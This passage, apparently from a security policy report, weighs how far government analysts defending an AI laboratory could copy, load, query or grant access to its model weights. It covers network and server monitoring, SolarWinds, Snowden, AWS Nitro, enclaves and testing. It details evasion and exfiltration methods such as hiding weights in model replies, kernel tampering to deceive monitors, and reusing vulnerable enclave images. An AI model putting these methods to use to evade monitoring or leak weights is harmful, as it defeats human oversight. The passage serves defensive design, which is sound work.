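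The later case became public in August 2024, when the press reported that Chinese hackers had entered American internet providers. Investigators eventually found that the hackers had breached at least nine telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile. American officials attribute the intrusions to a group called Salt Typhoon, which they believe works for China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers obtained records of the calls and messages of more than a million users. The FBI and CISA also said that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. According to press reports, this included a nearly complete list of the numbers that the Justice Department was wiretapping, which would let a foreign intelligence service see which of its agents were under suspicion.

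Public accounts are less clear about how far the hackers used the wiretapping systems themselves. The hackers had access to many other parts of the carriers' networks, and the accounts do not establish that they used the police function to listen to calls.

The two cases are evidence that a monitoring function attracts intruders, and that its builders cannot be sure who will end up using it. They are little help in estimating how often authorised analysts misuse the job, because neither shows an analyst doing so. A decrypting device would be a risk to the laboratory even if every government analyst were honest, because a foreign state that broke into it would get the same passwords and tokens as the analysts.

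### What the analyst loses by not decrypting

Without the content of the traffic, the analyst cannot recognise known malware crossing the network, read an intruder's commands, or tell which file left a server. A large transfer at night could be a backup or a theft. The analyst can still see that a server is sending far more data than usual, or that a machine contacts an unknown address every ten minutes, which is often a sign of malware waiting for instructions.

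The most serious loss is in detecting theft hidden in ordinary answers. An attacker who controls an inference server can encode pieces of the weights in the model's replies to customers, and the flow records would look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that an attacker could steal a 1-terabyte model this way in about a day if the data centre sends out about a terabyte a day.

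One proposed remedy is to rerun requests on a separate machine, with the same random numbers, and flag replies that the model would have been unlikely to produce. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic in which to hide data, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 days. But the checking machine needs the weights and the text of every request, so giving the network analyst control of it would give them access to what the laboratory is trying to withhold. A laboratory employee should run it and send the analyst the alerts.

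Much of the remaining content can be read on the servers, where programs handle it in decrypted form. The laboratory therefore gives up less than it might seem by leaving network traffic encrypted, but it then depends more on the people who watch the servers.

### Testing the network analyst's access

Testers should work from the analyst's desk, with the analyst's real accounts and equipment. They try to send data to any machine in the laboratory while an employee at the other end watches for anything arriving. If the design uses a one-way link, someone should also open the equipment and confirm that the analyst's end has no transmitter. That inspection justifies the grade "blocked" more than the failed attempts do.

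The laboratory then sends a fake password and a fake access token across its network, and the testers check whether either appears in anything the analyst receives. If one does, the design exposes credentials, whether or not anyone has misused them.

To test the bandwidth limit, an employee tries to send a large file of random data out of the weight enclave. If the limit is 100 kilobits per second, no more than 45 megabytes should get through in an hour. NIST's catalogue already calls for such tests, at a frequency that each organisation chooses. The exercise also shows whether the analyst notices the transfer, as they would need to in a real theft.

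The laboratory should repeat these tests after every software update, since an update is how the wiretapping function got into Vodafone's switches.

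## Monitoring the servers

An intruder who hides in encrypted traffic still has to run programs and open files on some machine, and the server analyst's job is to notice that activity. The analyst's power over the model depends on which layer of the machine they or their monitoring software control.

### Four layers of an ordinary server

Suppose the invented laboratory uses ordinary inference servers, whose main processors decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerators.

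The administrator account can open any file, read the memory of any running program, start and stop programs, and create other accounts.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through it to open a file or use the network, and it checks each request against the rules. An administrator can normally add code to the kernel and so easily gain control of it. That code can give false information to monitoring programs, much as the intruders at Vodafone Greece altered the commands that would have exposed them.

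The hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Because it allocates their memory, it can also read that memory on an ordinary server. It can pause a virtual machine and copy all of it, and programs inside have no reliable way to detect this.

The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board. It has its own network connection and runs on standby power, so it works even when the server is off. Technicians use it to repair servers remotely. Anyone who can log in to it can switch the server on, see its screen, type on its keyboard and start it from a disk image sent over the network.

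| Layer the analyst controls | Copying | Loading | Querying | Granting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | Read the decrypted weights from memory | Start the inference software with other settings | Send a request from the server itself | Edit the server's list of approved users |
| Kernel | Same, and hide it from other programs | Same, and hide it | Same, and hide it | Remove the check altogether |
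| Hypervisor | Copy the virtual machine's memory | Start a duplicate on spare accelerators | Send requests to the duplicate | Change settings on the virtual machine's disk |
| Management controller | Restart the server from another disk and act as administrator | Same | Same | Same |

The management controller is slightly weaker than the others because a restart clears the memory, and the server then has to fetch the decryption key again. It will get the key if the key management system identifies it only by its name or by a password stored on its disk. A restart also interrupts the service, so somebody should notice.

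An access-control list does not help much against any of this, even if it allows only the inference software to open the weight files. An administrator can add their own name to the list, switch to the account that the inference software uses, or read the weights from memory, where the list does not apply. NIST's mandatory access control can restrict even an administrator, but on an ordinary server the kernel enforces it, and someone who can change the kernel can remove it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running models in protected hardware, likewise argues against relying on software to isolate one program from another, because a second kernel module could switch the isolation off.

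A rule therefore restricts the analyst only if something the analyst cannot change, such as a separate machine or a chip, enforces it. The key management system is a separate machine, so an administrator of an inference server cannot edit the key system's rules. But those rules give little protection once the server has received the key for legitimate reasons.

An analyst with administrator rights on such a server can use all four abilities. The best grade the laboratory can claim is then "detectable", and only if the server immediately sends its records to another machine. The analyst could first stop the server from sending records, so the laboratory would also have to treat any interruption in the records as an alarm.

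### How a security agent turns into a way in

Most companies monitor their servers with a security agent, a program that the kernel notifies whenever a program starts, a file opens or a connection begins. The agent sends records of these events to a central console, where analysts can search them and write detection rules without having an administrator account on every server.

Monitoring agents often run with the highest privileges because they have to monitor every user's programs and keep working when an intruder with administrator rights tries to switch them off. Some agents run part of their code in the kernel. In July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's agent crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, because the part that read the update ran in the kernel.

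Many agents also have a remote-response function, which lets an analyst at the console open a command line on a server, stop a program or fetch a file. This is useful during an attack, but it also gives the analyst administrator rights without an account on the server, so a review of the server's accounts would not reveal this access.

Automatic updates give a similar power to whoever supplies the agent. The agent downloads new code and runs it with its own privileges, so the supplier can run any program on every server, even long after the laboratory inspected the original version. An agency that supplies the agent has this power even if its analyst can only read a screen.

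Detection rules can also be a problem, because in some products a rule can make the agent collect every file that matches a pattern, and someone could write a pattern that matches the weight files.

### SolarWinds

The best-known case of hackers getting in through a monitoring product is Orion, a program from the company SolarWinds that organisations used to monitor their networks and servers. Many customers gave it administrator passwords for the machines it monitored. Hackers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion from its source code, and inserted a back door there. SolarWinds then signed the infected updates and distributed them from March 2020.

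About 18,000 customers installed an Orion update containing the back door. It stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted the hackers in traffic that resembled Orion's own. The hackers went further into only a small share of these networks. The White House later put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

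The customers had followed the usual advice to install signed updates promptly. SolarWinds itself was a victim, so the case isn't evidence of how often a supplier would misuse its access. It does show how useful that access is to a foreign state. If an agency's software ran on every server in the invented laboratory, a foreign state could reach the weights by breaking into the agency.

### Snowden and the NSA's administrators

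The obvious case of misuse by an authorised person is Edward Snowden, who gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. He worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, and part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers.

According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. The classified network already had two ordinary download tools for administrators. He ran them on lists of web addresses, which he sometimes generated with simple scripts. He also used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives. He asked several colleagues for their credentials so that he could reach information he could not open himself. One of them later lost their clearance and resigned.

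The committee put the total at more than 1.5 million documents. It was plainly hostile to Snowden and interviewed neither him nor his co-workers. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. A rebuttal in Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's published summary one-sided and "contemptuous of fact". The committee's account of his methods cites the NSA's own technical reports, so it is probably more reliable than the account of his character.

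Government vetting did not stop Snowden. He held a Top Secret clearance and passed a polygraph on his second attempt before he moved to Hawaii. A reinvestigation completed in 2011 found nothing against him, but the government's counterintelligence office later judged it incomplete. The investigators had never spoken to his supervisors at the CIA, one of whom had recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about half a year. His case weakens the argument for government help a little, because better vetting is one of the main things an agency can offer a laboratory.

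The NSA responded to Edward Snowden's leaks with 40 measures under the name Secure the Net. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a "two-man rule", under which an administrator could reach or move important information only with another administrator present. He said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Alexander also planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent and have machines do much of the work of moving data and securing networks. Snowden had been one of about 1,000 administrators, according to HITB's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*.

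Three years later the Pentagon's inspector general checked seven of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) is now public, with many passages blacked out. It sorted the seven measures as follows:

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Effective | Sorting administrators into tiers with different rights; counting them and removing rights that they did not need |
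| Partly in place | Two-person access to data centres; a second login step for administrators |
| Not effective | Monitoring everyone with privileged access; reducing their number; reducing the number of people allowed to move data on removable media |

The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. At those sites, the two-person rule controlled entry to the room better than it controlled access to the machines inside.

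The NSA also did not know before the leak how many people had privileged access. It had kept its figures in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. It took the rights away from some users and made them reapply, then reported a reduction in their number. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number rose steadily after that.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the same audit, said that the NSA had cut the number of its administrators. Both statements could be true, because administrators are only some of the people with privileged access. The published audit blacks out the figures, so it does not show whether Alexander's 90 per cent cut happened.

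The NSA told the auditors that nobody can eliminate insider risk, and that it had made extensive progress in a short time. Both points are reasonable, and the agency may have done much better since 2016. But it had a strong motive and three years to control its own administrators, and it still fell short. A laboratory should therefore not accept an agency's assurance that it supervises its analysts closely, and should limit what the analysts can do on the laboratory's own machines.

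### Limiting the monitoring software

The simplest limit on government staff is a monitoring agent that sends records out and accepts no commands. The laboratory should leave command functions out of the program, because whoever administers the console could turn off a "report-only" setting. It should also strip passwords and access tokens from the records, since people sometimes type them into commands.

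A report-only agent prevents the analyst from following up. The analyst can see that an unknown program started at three in the morning but cannot retrieve it, and the intruder may delete it before a laboratory employee can retrieve it. To help with this, the agent could save a copy of each new program in a store that the analyst can read. The store needs a daily size limit, in case the analyst has an accomplice on the server who disguises pieces of the weights as programs. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying the 1-terabyte model this way would take about 2.7 years, and copying the 144-gigabyte compressed version would take 144 days.

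A report-only agent can still change with its next update. The laboratory can prevent this by building the agent from source code that its staff have read and by installing every update itself. The agency then contributes detection rules, which a laboratory employee reviews before installing. This shifts some of the risk to the laboratory's engineers, so two of them should approve each version.

An agency's main advantage is its knowledge of foreign hackers' tools, but it may not want to show classified detection rules to laboratory employees without clearances. It can instead run those rules on its own machines, against the records it receives. This works for anything that appears in the records, such as a program's digital fingerprint or the address it contacted, but not for malware that stays in a server's memory and leaves few traces elsewhere. The laboratory's engineers also see far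 fewer attacks than a large security company does, so their own monitoring software would probably miss attacks that a commercial product would catch.

### Running only approved code

Another approach is an allow-by-exception policy, under which a server runs only the programs on an approved list, no matter who asks. Thiergart and colleagues apply this policy to weight enclaves, where every program must pass testing before anyone signs it.

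They also ban interactive coding environments there. A command line or Python session counts as one approved program, but it runs any instructions typed into it. If the list of approved programs includes one, an analyst with access to it needs no other program to copy the weights. Such a list would also have allowed Snowden's download tools, because the NSA had put them on the network for its administrators. The list can therefore include little beyond what inference and monitoring need.

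A signature proves only who approved a program, and the infected updates to SolarWinds' Orion software carried a valid one. Anyone who holds the signing key can approve any program, which amounts to the power to grant access, so no government employee should be able to sign alone.

On an ordinary server, the kernel checks code signatures, and someone who controls the kernel can skip the check. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the accelerator to check every piece of code it runs and to keep the server out of the accelerator's memory, even when someone with privileged access makes the request. They say current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, these protections depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so they are part of the wider problem of running the model in hardware that its operators cannot read.

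The drawback for analysts is that they cannot bring their own tools to an investigation. A new tool might have to wait days for testing and a signature. The laboratory could approve a set of tools in advance, but a tool that can read all of a server's memory can also copy the weights. A safer tool would report only fingerprints of what is in memory.

Limiting which programs a server can run also helps the analyst spot suspicious activity. If a server is supposed to run only 30 programs, an attempt to run any other is a clear warning. An ordinary server runs so many that the analyst could easily miss one more.

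### Servers without operator logins

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went further with its Nitro System, the design behind the servers it rents out. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how it moved storage, networking and management off the main processor and onto separate cards with their own chips. The remaining hypervisor has no command line, networking software or general-purpose file system. The cards install only signed updates. A security chip sits between the management controller and the main processor. At start-up, it keeps both halted until the system has verified their firmware, the built-in software that starts them.

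AWS staff cannot log in to these servers. To maintain them, staff choose from a fixed set of requests, and the system authenticates and logs each one. According to AWS, none of the requests gives access to customers' data, and even its most privileged staff cannot bypass this restriction.

AWS also says that this design sometimes prevents its engineers from diagnosing a subtle fault on the machine where it occurs, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. A security analyst would have the same trouble with an intrusion, which is harder to reproduce than a fault. But the design's simplicity does make some intrusions easier to spot. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor never starts a connection, so any attempt to do so is a clear sign of a flaw or a break-in.

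AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review seven claims about Nitro, including that no employee can log in to a server, that every administrative request leaves a record, and that no employee can put code directly on a server. Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the design fully supports all seven (*API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the review).

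The review covered only the design. Redford and Kuan interviewed Nitro engineers and read documents from AWS, but did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the code of the hypervisor, the cards or physical security, and they write that they cannot vouch that the real system matches the design. Others have since described the result more generously. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for instance, write that it is hard for outsiders to verify that a provider has restricted its operators, but that a third party verified this for Nitro.

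AWS has since strengthened part of the evidence. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an AWS engineer, reports a mathematical proof that a small component of the hypervisor keeps virtual machines' data private. The proof covers the code that starts, runs and shuts down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs, which would cover some of what NCC Group left out.

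Redford and Kuan also argue that AWS employees have no incentive to seek access to customers' data, and that such access would go against the company's business goals. This argument does not apply to an agency that has said it wants access to all the models. A laboratory that copied the Nitro design could rely on the technical barriers but not on staff incentives.

The design also protects a virtual machine only from people outside it. If the laboratory installs a security agent inside the virtual machine that runs the model, the agent's users regain much of the access that Nitro removes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving such agents out as one way to restrict operators. They also warn that someone can still use the administration interfaces to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policy. Anyone with rights to these interfaces can grant access, so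 the server analyst should have no such rights.

No single remedy is enough for the invented laboratory, but it could sensibly combine inference servers that nobody can log in to, a short list of signed programs, and a report-only agent that it builds itself. The server analyst would then need a second party to do anything on a server beyond reading records. The main loss is live investigation, which an incident responder might still need briefly during an attack.

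### Testing the server analyst's access

The laboratory should set up a decoy, a small model with worthless weights on a server configured exactly like the real servers. Testers should then use the analyst's accounts to try to copy the decoy's weights, start a second copy, get an answer from it and add a user to its approved list.

They should also try to run a harmless program that writes one line to a file on the server, using the agent's console, a detection rule and the management controller. If the line appears, the analyst can run code on the server. The laboratory should then assume that all four abilities are "detectable" at best, even if the attempts on the decoy failed.

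The agency tests the update process by submitting a detection rule with a harmless extra instruction that the reviewers do not know about. If the reviewers miss it, the review does not work. Tests alone cannot prove that the agent accepts no commands, so someone outside both the agency and the team that built the agent should also read its code.

Testers should also stop the agent on one server and time how long anyone takes to react. If it takes longer than the roughly 13 minutes needed to copy the weights, the reaction would come too late.

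Finally, the laboratory should list every person and program able to run code on an inference server, using data from the machines instead of a spreadsheet. The list should contain no government staff except in an emergency. The laboratory should update it every month, because at the NSA the number of privileged users started rising again soon after the agency reported a reduction.

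## Running the model in hardware its operators cannot read

The Nitro design depends on servers that AWS builds for itself. Confidential computing offers similar protection on servers that a laboratory can buy. The program runs in an enclave, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that it never gives to the machine's administrators. Someone who controls the hypervisor can still copy the memory of a virtual machine running in an enclave, but they get only encrypted data.

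Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked this technique fourth among the most important priorities in AI security, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5. In the hypothetical laboratory, it might let a government analyst administer a server running the model without being able to read the weights.

### From encrypted weights to an answer

The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with some details from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. The enclave is a whole virtual machine, and the key management system runs on a separate machine.

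1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and puts the files in ordinary storage. Only the key management system has the key.
2. An operator starts a virtual machine from an approved image, a file containing the operating system, the inference software and everything else the machine needs.
3. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Engineers call this measurement. Changing even one byte of the software produces a different fingerprint.
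4. The key management system sends the machine a random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and a temporary public key that the enclave has just made. This statement is the attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
5. The key management system checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved images. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The operator's machines carry this message but cannot open it.
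6. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory.
7. The enclave sends the weights over an encrypted link to the accelerators, which have also attested. Each accelerator decrypts its share into memory that the rest of the server cannot read.
8. A user's encrypted request arrives. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

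If the enclave decrypts the requests, the operator stores files, starts machines and forwards messages without holding anything readable. The laboratory could instead have a gateway outside the enclave decrypt the requests, which is simpler, but whoever runs the gateway can then read every prompt and answer.

These measures protect the weights only during inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the weights usually exist in readable form before then, because training happens outside an enclave, and that an insecure backup could defeat this protection. They suggest either destroying the readable copies once the encrypted ones exist or training inside an enclave. Until the laboratory does one of these, it should keep government analysts off the training servers.

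### NVIDIA's platform operator

NVIDIA has published a reference design, last updated in June 2026, for companies that run another company's secret model on their own servers. The design has to keep the model from the people who look after the servers, so it is close to what the invented laboratory needs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes what each party controls and what the others should keep from it. The last column of the table adds each party's closest match in the invented laboratory.

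| Party in NVIDIA's design | Controls | Not trusted with | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, software image, rules for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, data and logs | The laboratory |
| Customer | Who may send requests, and what the service may record | Readable weights, model keys | Also the laboratory |
| Platform operator | Servers, network, storage, monitoring, incident response | Readable weights, model keys, memory of the running model | Network analyst, server analyst, hardware inspector, incident responder |
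| Key-release authority | List of approved fingerprints, key management system | Control of the servers | Key custodian |

Most of the government staff's work would fall under the platform operator's duties, and the design gives operators a reasonable amount of information. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, they can see processor and memory use, accelerator health, service speed, errors, and a record of every attestation and key release. They do not see prompts, answers, keys or weights. The log auditor could work from the same records.

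The design also suits incident responders fairly well. In an emergency, the operator can restart or replace the virtual machine without gaining the key or a login to the machine. If the repair changes any measured software, the key management system does not release the key until someone has reviewed and approved the new fingerprint.

NVIDIA says that the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator or a physical attack, so the other two roles, the key custodian and the hardware inspector, need separate barriers.

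A laboratory could also choose the wrong mode. NVIDIA's documentation describes a separate mode for "AI labs and model providers operating dedicated hosts", which protects the model from the owner of the building and the hardware, but the laboratory's own host software and administrators remain trusted. Government analysts who administered those hosts would be trusted too. To keep them out, the laboratory would need the mode that isolates a confidential virtual machine from the host's software.

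The model's size is also a problem, though probably a temporary one. The set-up in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives each virtual machine a single accelerator with 96 gigabytes of memory, and even all eight accelerators in that server could not hold a 1-terabyte model. But Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight larger accelerators with the protection switched on. Those eight have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, which would be enough.

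### Using a model without reading it

The biggest difference between NVIDIA's case and the invented laboratory is that NVIDIA's customer has paid to use the model. The design has to stop the customer's staff from stealing the weights, but it doesn't need to stop the customer from asking the model questions. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says, "The host can run the service, but it cannot read the model".

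Suppose the incident responder starts the approved image on a spare server. The hardware is genuine and the fingerprint is on the list, so the key management system releases the key, and a new copy of the model starts. Attestation establishes which software is running on which hardware, but not who started the software, why, or who will send it requests.

To run the model, the responder still has to get a request accepted. In NVIDIA's design, an application layer in front of the virtual machine checks callers' identities, and NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* places the service behind whatever gateway the platform already uses. If the virtual machine accepts every request from the gateway, anyone who administers the gateway can query the model, even while the enclave fully protects the weights.

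The laboratory must therefore make the enclave itself check each caller, for example by requiring a signature from a key on an approved list. The measured image must contain either the list or the key that verifies the laboratory's signature on it. If an operator then adds a name, the change fails because it either alters the fingerprint or leaves the list without a valid signature. The enclave must also reject old signed lists, which might include someone the laboratory has since removed.

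The laboratory also needs to prevent the operator from starting the model alone. The key management system could require a laboratory employee's approval before releasing the decryption key each time, and could limit the number of copies. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This would stop the defenders only if they cannot reconnect the system themselves.

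If the laboratory had 200 inference servers and each restarted once a month, employees would have to approve about seven starts a day, some in the middle of the night. They might begin to approve requests without checking them. The laboratory could reduce the number of requests by approving planned maintenance in advance, for named servers and a limited period.

With an enclave alone, loading and querying by someone who administers the servers and the surrounding network are "detectable" at best. With both additions, they move up to "needs a second party". Copying also gets that grade rather than "blocked", even though the hardware encrypts the memory, because whoever approves the images could approve one that leaks the weights.

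Operators can still switch the service off by cutting the power, blocking the network or refusing to start the virtual machine, and NVIDIA says confidential computing does not prevent this. A responder needs this ability to contain an attack. But an agency in a dispute with the laboratory could also use it as leverage, so the laboratory should be able to restart the service without the agency's help.

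### Who writes and checks the approved software

The software inside the enclave handles the decrypted weights. The hardware protects whatever software the laboratory has approved, including any back door in it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone with a stake to be able to read the image's source code. The enclave program should be a general loader that receives the weights and runs them. It should contain no secrets, since anyone who has the image can reverse-engineer it. One well-made program might then serve many models with few changes, which would make careful review more practical.

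Reading the source code is not enough, because the server runs a program compiled from it. A compromised build machine could add something that is not in the source, as happened at SolarWinds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance. An agency that built the image for the laboratory could add a way to copy the model.

A reproducible build addresses this. The laboratory sets up the build so that the same source always produces a byte-for-byte identical file. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because the tools record the build time or process files in a different order. Two parties can then build the image separately and compare the results. They have to compare the compiled program, the container that holds it, and the final enclave image. An attacker would need to compromise both parties' build systems in the same way.

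This lets the agency do useful work without access to the model. Its specialists could review the source, build their own copy and report any difference from the laboratory's. The laboratory would use its own copy, so the agency could object but could not insert anything.

The image also contains other people's software, such as an operating system, a programming language and machine-learning libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. According to a 2016 conference talk they cite, some enclave build tools came from the manufacturer's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

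Debug modes are another weakness. Suppliers provide them because developers need to look inside an enclave while building it. Google Cloud, for example, offers a debug image that runs a remote-login server, and tells customers to switch to the production image before working with sensitive data. The key management system must not release the real key to any machine in debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it does, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside an enclave as well.

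An operator may also be able to read the weights by running an old version of the image that is still approved. Suppose version 12 has a flaw that lets a specially written request take control of the enclave. The laboratory fixes it in version 13 but leaves version 12 on the approved list. An operator can start version 12, which passes attestation because it is genuine, and then use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The laboratory should remove each version's fingerprint from the list when it retires that version, even though this makes it harder to go back if the new one fails.

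### Apple's published software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is probably the best-known system whose operator invites outsiders to check the software. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records the fingerprint of each production release in a public log, from which it cannot remove entries without detection. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested fingerprints appear in the log. Apple also publishes the software images, the source code of some security-critical parts, and a tool that lets researchers run the images on their own computers.

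The log makes it difficult for Apple to secretly treat one person differently. To run a special version that recorded someone's requests, Apple would have to publish that version's fingerprint, and researchers might ask what it was.

As of late 2025, neither Apple nor Meta, which runs a similar service for WhatsApp, had fully reproducible builds. Outsiders could examine the software Apple published but could not confirm that all of it came from the source code they had read. An auditor of Meta's system rated the same shortcoming as serious, because changing a single instruction could add a back door.

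The log could work in much the same way for the invented laboratory, although Private Cloud Compute protects users' requests from Apple and the laboratory wants to protect its weights from the people defending them. The key management system would take the place of the phone and release the key only to images whose fingerprints are in the log. People outside both the laboratory and the government could watch the log for unexplained entries.

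A laboratory may be less willing than Apple to publish its software. Thiergart and colleagues say that research and software that could help a rival need protection, and the code for running a model efficiently may well qualify. The laboratory could publish only the fingerprints and let a few vetted outsiders read the code. This would give weaker assurance than publication, since the reviewers could miss problems that thousands of researchers might find.

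### How much the protection slows the model down

Enclaves slow inference only slightly if engineers configure the software properly. A large slowdown would make a laboratory reluctant to use them.

| Work | Accelerators | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
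| Same model, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, standard software | One B200 | 35 to 39 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | H100 | 4 to 8 per cent | Chrapek and Copik |

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off. The arithmetic inside the chip ran at almost the same speed either way. The delay came from communication, because each instruction that the main processor sends to an accelerator takes at least 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of the model, a step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When they recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as a single instruction, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

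With several accelerators, encrypting the traffic between them is the main cause of slowdown. The slowdown is therefore greater with eight B200s than with four, and greater for training, which exchanges far more data.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so other measurements are useful. Chrapek and Copik, researchers at ETH Zurich, found a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100 accelerator in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The loss shrank as they processed more or longer requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200, the H100's successor.

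These tests do not show how much performance the invented laboratory would lose. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran had 397 billion parameters, and they measured neither the time for attestation and start-up nor the overhead of spreading one model over several servers. Still, even an 8 per cent loss of inference capacity would be modest for this much protection. The 35 to 39 per cent figure matters mainly because an engineer who saw it might switch the protection off.

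### Limits of current hardware

The SL5 draft identifies several security gaps in the accelerators that laboratories can buy. The protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights even if the accelerator worked correctly. Manufacturers also do not promise protection against physical attacks.

The chips also lack a defence against the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues describe. For example, someone who controls the order in which an accelerator runs its many small programs might use approved ones to move the weights to the place where answers leave. The chip could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the laboratory's need to trust the main processor. The other option is to combine the small programs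 into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, which needs no help from the chip's manufacturer but takes more work.

New hardware closes some of the gaps. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, which NVIDIA says is in full production, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. That would help with a model too large for one server, but the protected area still includes the main processors. Thiergart and colleagues say new security features take years to develop, and they list as an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will arrive in time.

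Outsiders also find the hardware hard to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protection, found that the system encrypts most of the data but leaves some information about the messages between processor and accelerator readable. The researchers say that its proprietary parts still make it hard to analyze.

An agency with a store of unpublished flaws might know of one in a processor's enclave. It might also be able to obtain a forged attestation. The hardware's signature is convincing only because a manufacturer such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA vouches for the key that made it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who steals or breaks the underlying signing key can forge attestations. If the key management system accepted a forged attestation, it would release the weights' key to an ordinary machine. All three manufacturers are American, and the American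 government might be able to pressure them, although there is no public evidence that it has done so for this purpose. The laboratory could reduce the risk by recording each chip's identity at installation and releasing keys only to those chips.

Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust enclaves, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference in 2025, and work from 2026 suggests that it still is for large models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports a system 4.51 times faster than an earlier one, which took 1,652 seconds on the same input. The new system therefore needs about six minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

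If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same calculation would take almost 13 hours for the invented laboratory's model. A 300-word answer takes about 400 passes. The system also encrypts the user's input, whereas the laboratory would need to hide the weights. Other researchers are trying to spread the work over several accelerators, as in *TurboFHE* (2026), but the calculation would have to run many thousands of times faster to be practical for the laboratory.

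### What the defenders can no longer see

An enclave also hides its activity from the analysts who are supposed to protect it. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes inference in an enclave as "completely invisible to the outside world". If an attacker uses a flaw in the inference software to take control of the enclave, the server analyst's monitoring agent on the host will still show a virtual machine running normally.

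The usual methods of investigation also fail. Nobody can log in, and copying the memory gives only encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for tracing activity on the accelerator switch off when the protection is on, so that they cannot leak data. The two had to turn on debug mode to time individual instructions, which a laboratory should never allow on a machine with real weights.

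The laboratory could put a monitoring agent inside the image. The agent would then be part of the measured software, so nobody could update it or add a command function without changing the fingerprint. It could report a short, fixed list of items, such as an unexpected program starting, a rejected caller, or the amount of data sent out. But the agent adds code next to the decrypted weights, and its reports could carry stolen data, so its output needs a strict size limit.

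Analysts might still notice signs from outside, such as accelerators that are busy when there are no requests, far more outgoing data than the answers should need, or a key release at an odd time. These signs would reveal a crude attack, but a careful intruder could probably avoid them.

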